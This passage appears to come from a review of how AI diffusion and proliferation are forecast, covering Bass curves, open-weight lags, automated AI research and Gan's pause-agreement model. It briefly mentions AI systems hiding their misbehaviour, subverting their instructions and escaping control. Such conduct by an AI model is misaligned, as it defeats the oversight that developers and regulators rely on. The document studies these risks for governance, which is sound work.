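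*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that proliferation raises the risk of losing control of AI because more actors would have to join a coordinated pause. If each developer had a 99% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them kept to it would be 97% with three developers but only 13% with 200.

However, more developers need not mean more risk. Wider access to AI could strengthen defences, making each unsafe developer less likely to cause a disaster. In the example with 400 developers, the total risk would return to 18% if the yearly risk from each of the 12 unsafe ones fell from 2% to about 1.7%. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If all the unsafe developers had copied one flawed model, they might fail together. Disasters would then be less frequent, but each could be much larger.

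The safe share is a better guide to risk when each adopter's precautions mainly protect itself or its own customers. For example, a patient who goes to the nearest hospital has good reason to care what share of hospitals check their diagnostic tools. The share is a poor guide to the risk from bioweapons or an AI that escapes control, because one failure can harm everyone.

Bass curves and counts of safety frameworks are the most likely to mislead in this way, because they give only a share or number of adopters. Gan's model adds up the danger from both countries, but treats each country as a single developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of competing firms includes the number of firms directly, so it can show a race becoming more dangerous as more firms join.

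### Past technologies as a guide

Forecasters have compared AI with hybrid corn, electric power and nuclear weapons, and each comparison fits part of the problem. Narayanan's *AI Normal Technology* relies on the electrification of factories. That history may help predict how slowly a hospital will adopt a diagnostic tool, but it is a poor guide to how criminals will adopt AI, because they can ignore the law and tolerate attacks that often fail.

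Nuclear weapons are a closer match for AI's possible harm but a poor match for how it spreads. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that a bomb requires rare materials and complex facilities, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) adds that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas dangerous AI capabilities spread gradually, by several routes and to far more actors. Treaty inspectors looking for the AI equivalent of an enrichment plant could therefore miss most of the spread.

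*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) mentions the argument that the spread of nuclear weapons kept the peace through deterrence, which other scholars reject. Deterrence would in any case work poorly against a group that victims can't identify.

Data on past products are also a biased sample. Langrené and colleagues retell Rogers's story of the Dvorak keyboard, which appeared in 1932 and offered faster, more comfortable typing. It never displaced QWERTY, which was designed to slow typists down so that early typewriters wouldn't jam. Averages of past Bass coefficients probably leave out such failures, because a product that hardly anyone adopts leaves no curve to fit. A safety measure could be better than what developers use now and still fail to spread, especially if switching is expensive.

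The record of how AI itself has spread is short and uneven. Roman and Bertolotti cite a study of an American university where AI adoption outpaced the classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34, and work on American patents in which different branches of AI had different life cycles. These results give reason to doubt the usual coefficients for AI use, but little evidence about how dangerous capabilities spread.

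### Forecasts that change behaviour

A forecast about AI may itself affect how people build and use AI. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, European firms planned to invest more in AI after learning the true adoption figures.

A warning can also help prevent the harm it predicts. In July 2026 AISI used its estimate of the open-weight lag to urge defenders to prepare. If they prepare, fewer attacks will succeed, and the warning may look exaggerated afterwards. A government may instead read a short lag as a reason to race, which could make it less careful.

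Rivals also respond to each other's position. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state holds back from deploying unless it catches up. Its behaviour would then change suddenly, even though a curve of its capability would show nothing unusual at that point.

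Most diffusion models leave such reactions out. In Gan's simulations, the follower's research programme and growth in computing power stay fixed whatever the leader does. A pause might lead countries to buy more chips, or fewer. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, an agreement in Gan's main example would be supportable only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. But Gan notes that governments may find it easier to cooperate than the model allows if they expect to renew an agreement repeatedly.

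Acemoglu and Lensman likewise describe how fast one society should adopt a risky technology, but don't include a rival that refuses to wait. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggests that a foreign competitor with less safe AI could undermine their conclusions. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating what policy each forecast assumes and adding a second forecast of what would happen if people acted on the first.

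### When AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, the speed at which AI spreads changes. The simple versions of the Bass and cost-threshold models hold that speed constant, and forecasts from measured lags usually assume those lags will last.

In the earlier example, a capability costs $100 million to train at first, and that price falls sixfold a year. It reaches $1 million after 2.6 years and $10,000 after 5.1. If AI doubled the pace of research every year and everyone shared the results, the price would reach $1 million after about 1.5 years and $10,000 after 2.2. The time between access for a company and access for an individual would shrink from 31 months to less than nine, so society would have much less time to learn from companies' access before individuals gained it too.

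Leaders may not share those results, however. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the largest developers could run more automated researchers, and more capable ones, than anyone else, which would widen their advantage. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader's research doubles in speed, while its own pace stays the same. A year later, the follower would need 18 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level, up from six. But the measured lag, the time since the leader passed the follower's current level, would have risen only to nine months. A forecaster relying on that lag would underestimate how far ahead the leader had moved.

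Theft would matter more too. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn that a stolen system could go on improving after it leaked. The thieves could use it to build stronger systems without hiring a team of skilled researchers. Clymer and colleagues call rapid self-improvement speculative and say it may never happen. If it did, a model could leak while fairly harmless and become dangerous months later, so defenders would need to prepare for what it might become.

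In Gan's model, research already speeds up as AI improves. With the same computing power, it is ten times as fast at the top of the capability index as at the bottom. But a follower with its own automated researchers might also depend less on the leader. Gan finds that a follower six months behind a paused leader, with the same computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

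The effect on safety depends on whether safety or capability research speeds up more. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to automate because safety is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Suppose that in Gan's model a year's capability progress took only six months, while safety research ran 50% faster. The safety research done in those six months would cut the danger of later AI to 46% of what it would otherwise have been, compared with 36% after a full year of research at normal speed.

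Automated research could also help with oversight. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents leave detailed logs and that developers can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical and unacceptable with human staff. But hospitals, regulators and courts may not speed up at all. Clymer and colleagues say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, which is longer than the time between the two price levels in the faster example.

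### The case for simple models

Simple models are worth keeping despite these failures, because the alternative is often a forecast whose assumptions nobody has written down. Someone who says that safety will "keep up" with capability may be imagining a rising safe share, a steady lag or a leader that uses its best models for defence. A forecaster who writes an equation has to choose between these. AISI fitted a doubling time to its hacking tests while describing the method as imperfect, and within months it was clear that new models had broken the trend. A vaguer claim that hacking ability was "improving quickly" would have remained true but uninformative.

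Simple models also show which quantities are worth measuring. When Gan varied the inputs one at a time, the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring changed the agreement's end date most, while the time AI takes to reach the top of the index had little effect. A government that wants such an agreement may therefore learn more by testing inspection methods than by working out when advanced AI will arrive.

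For automated research, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. They suggest checking whether safety research is falling behind by comparing how well AI performs on safety and capability tasks and by surveying staff who do each kind of work. Companies could share sensitive figures confidentially with governments or auditors. It would also help to count the capable developers who lack adequate safeguards, because a percentage hides that number, as in the example with 400 developers.

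Adding detail does not always improve a forecast. Van Den Bulte and Lilien found that extra parameters made their estimates drift more. A simple model is also easier for outsiders to check. Modeling Cooperation built its web app so that people could change the assumptions and compare the results, and Gan's paper has a similar companion page. These tools only help readers who use them, and it is easier to quote "month 18.9" than the assumptions behind it, although Gan warns that the dates in the agreement model are not estimates of how long a treaty would last.
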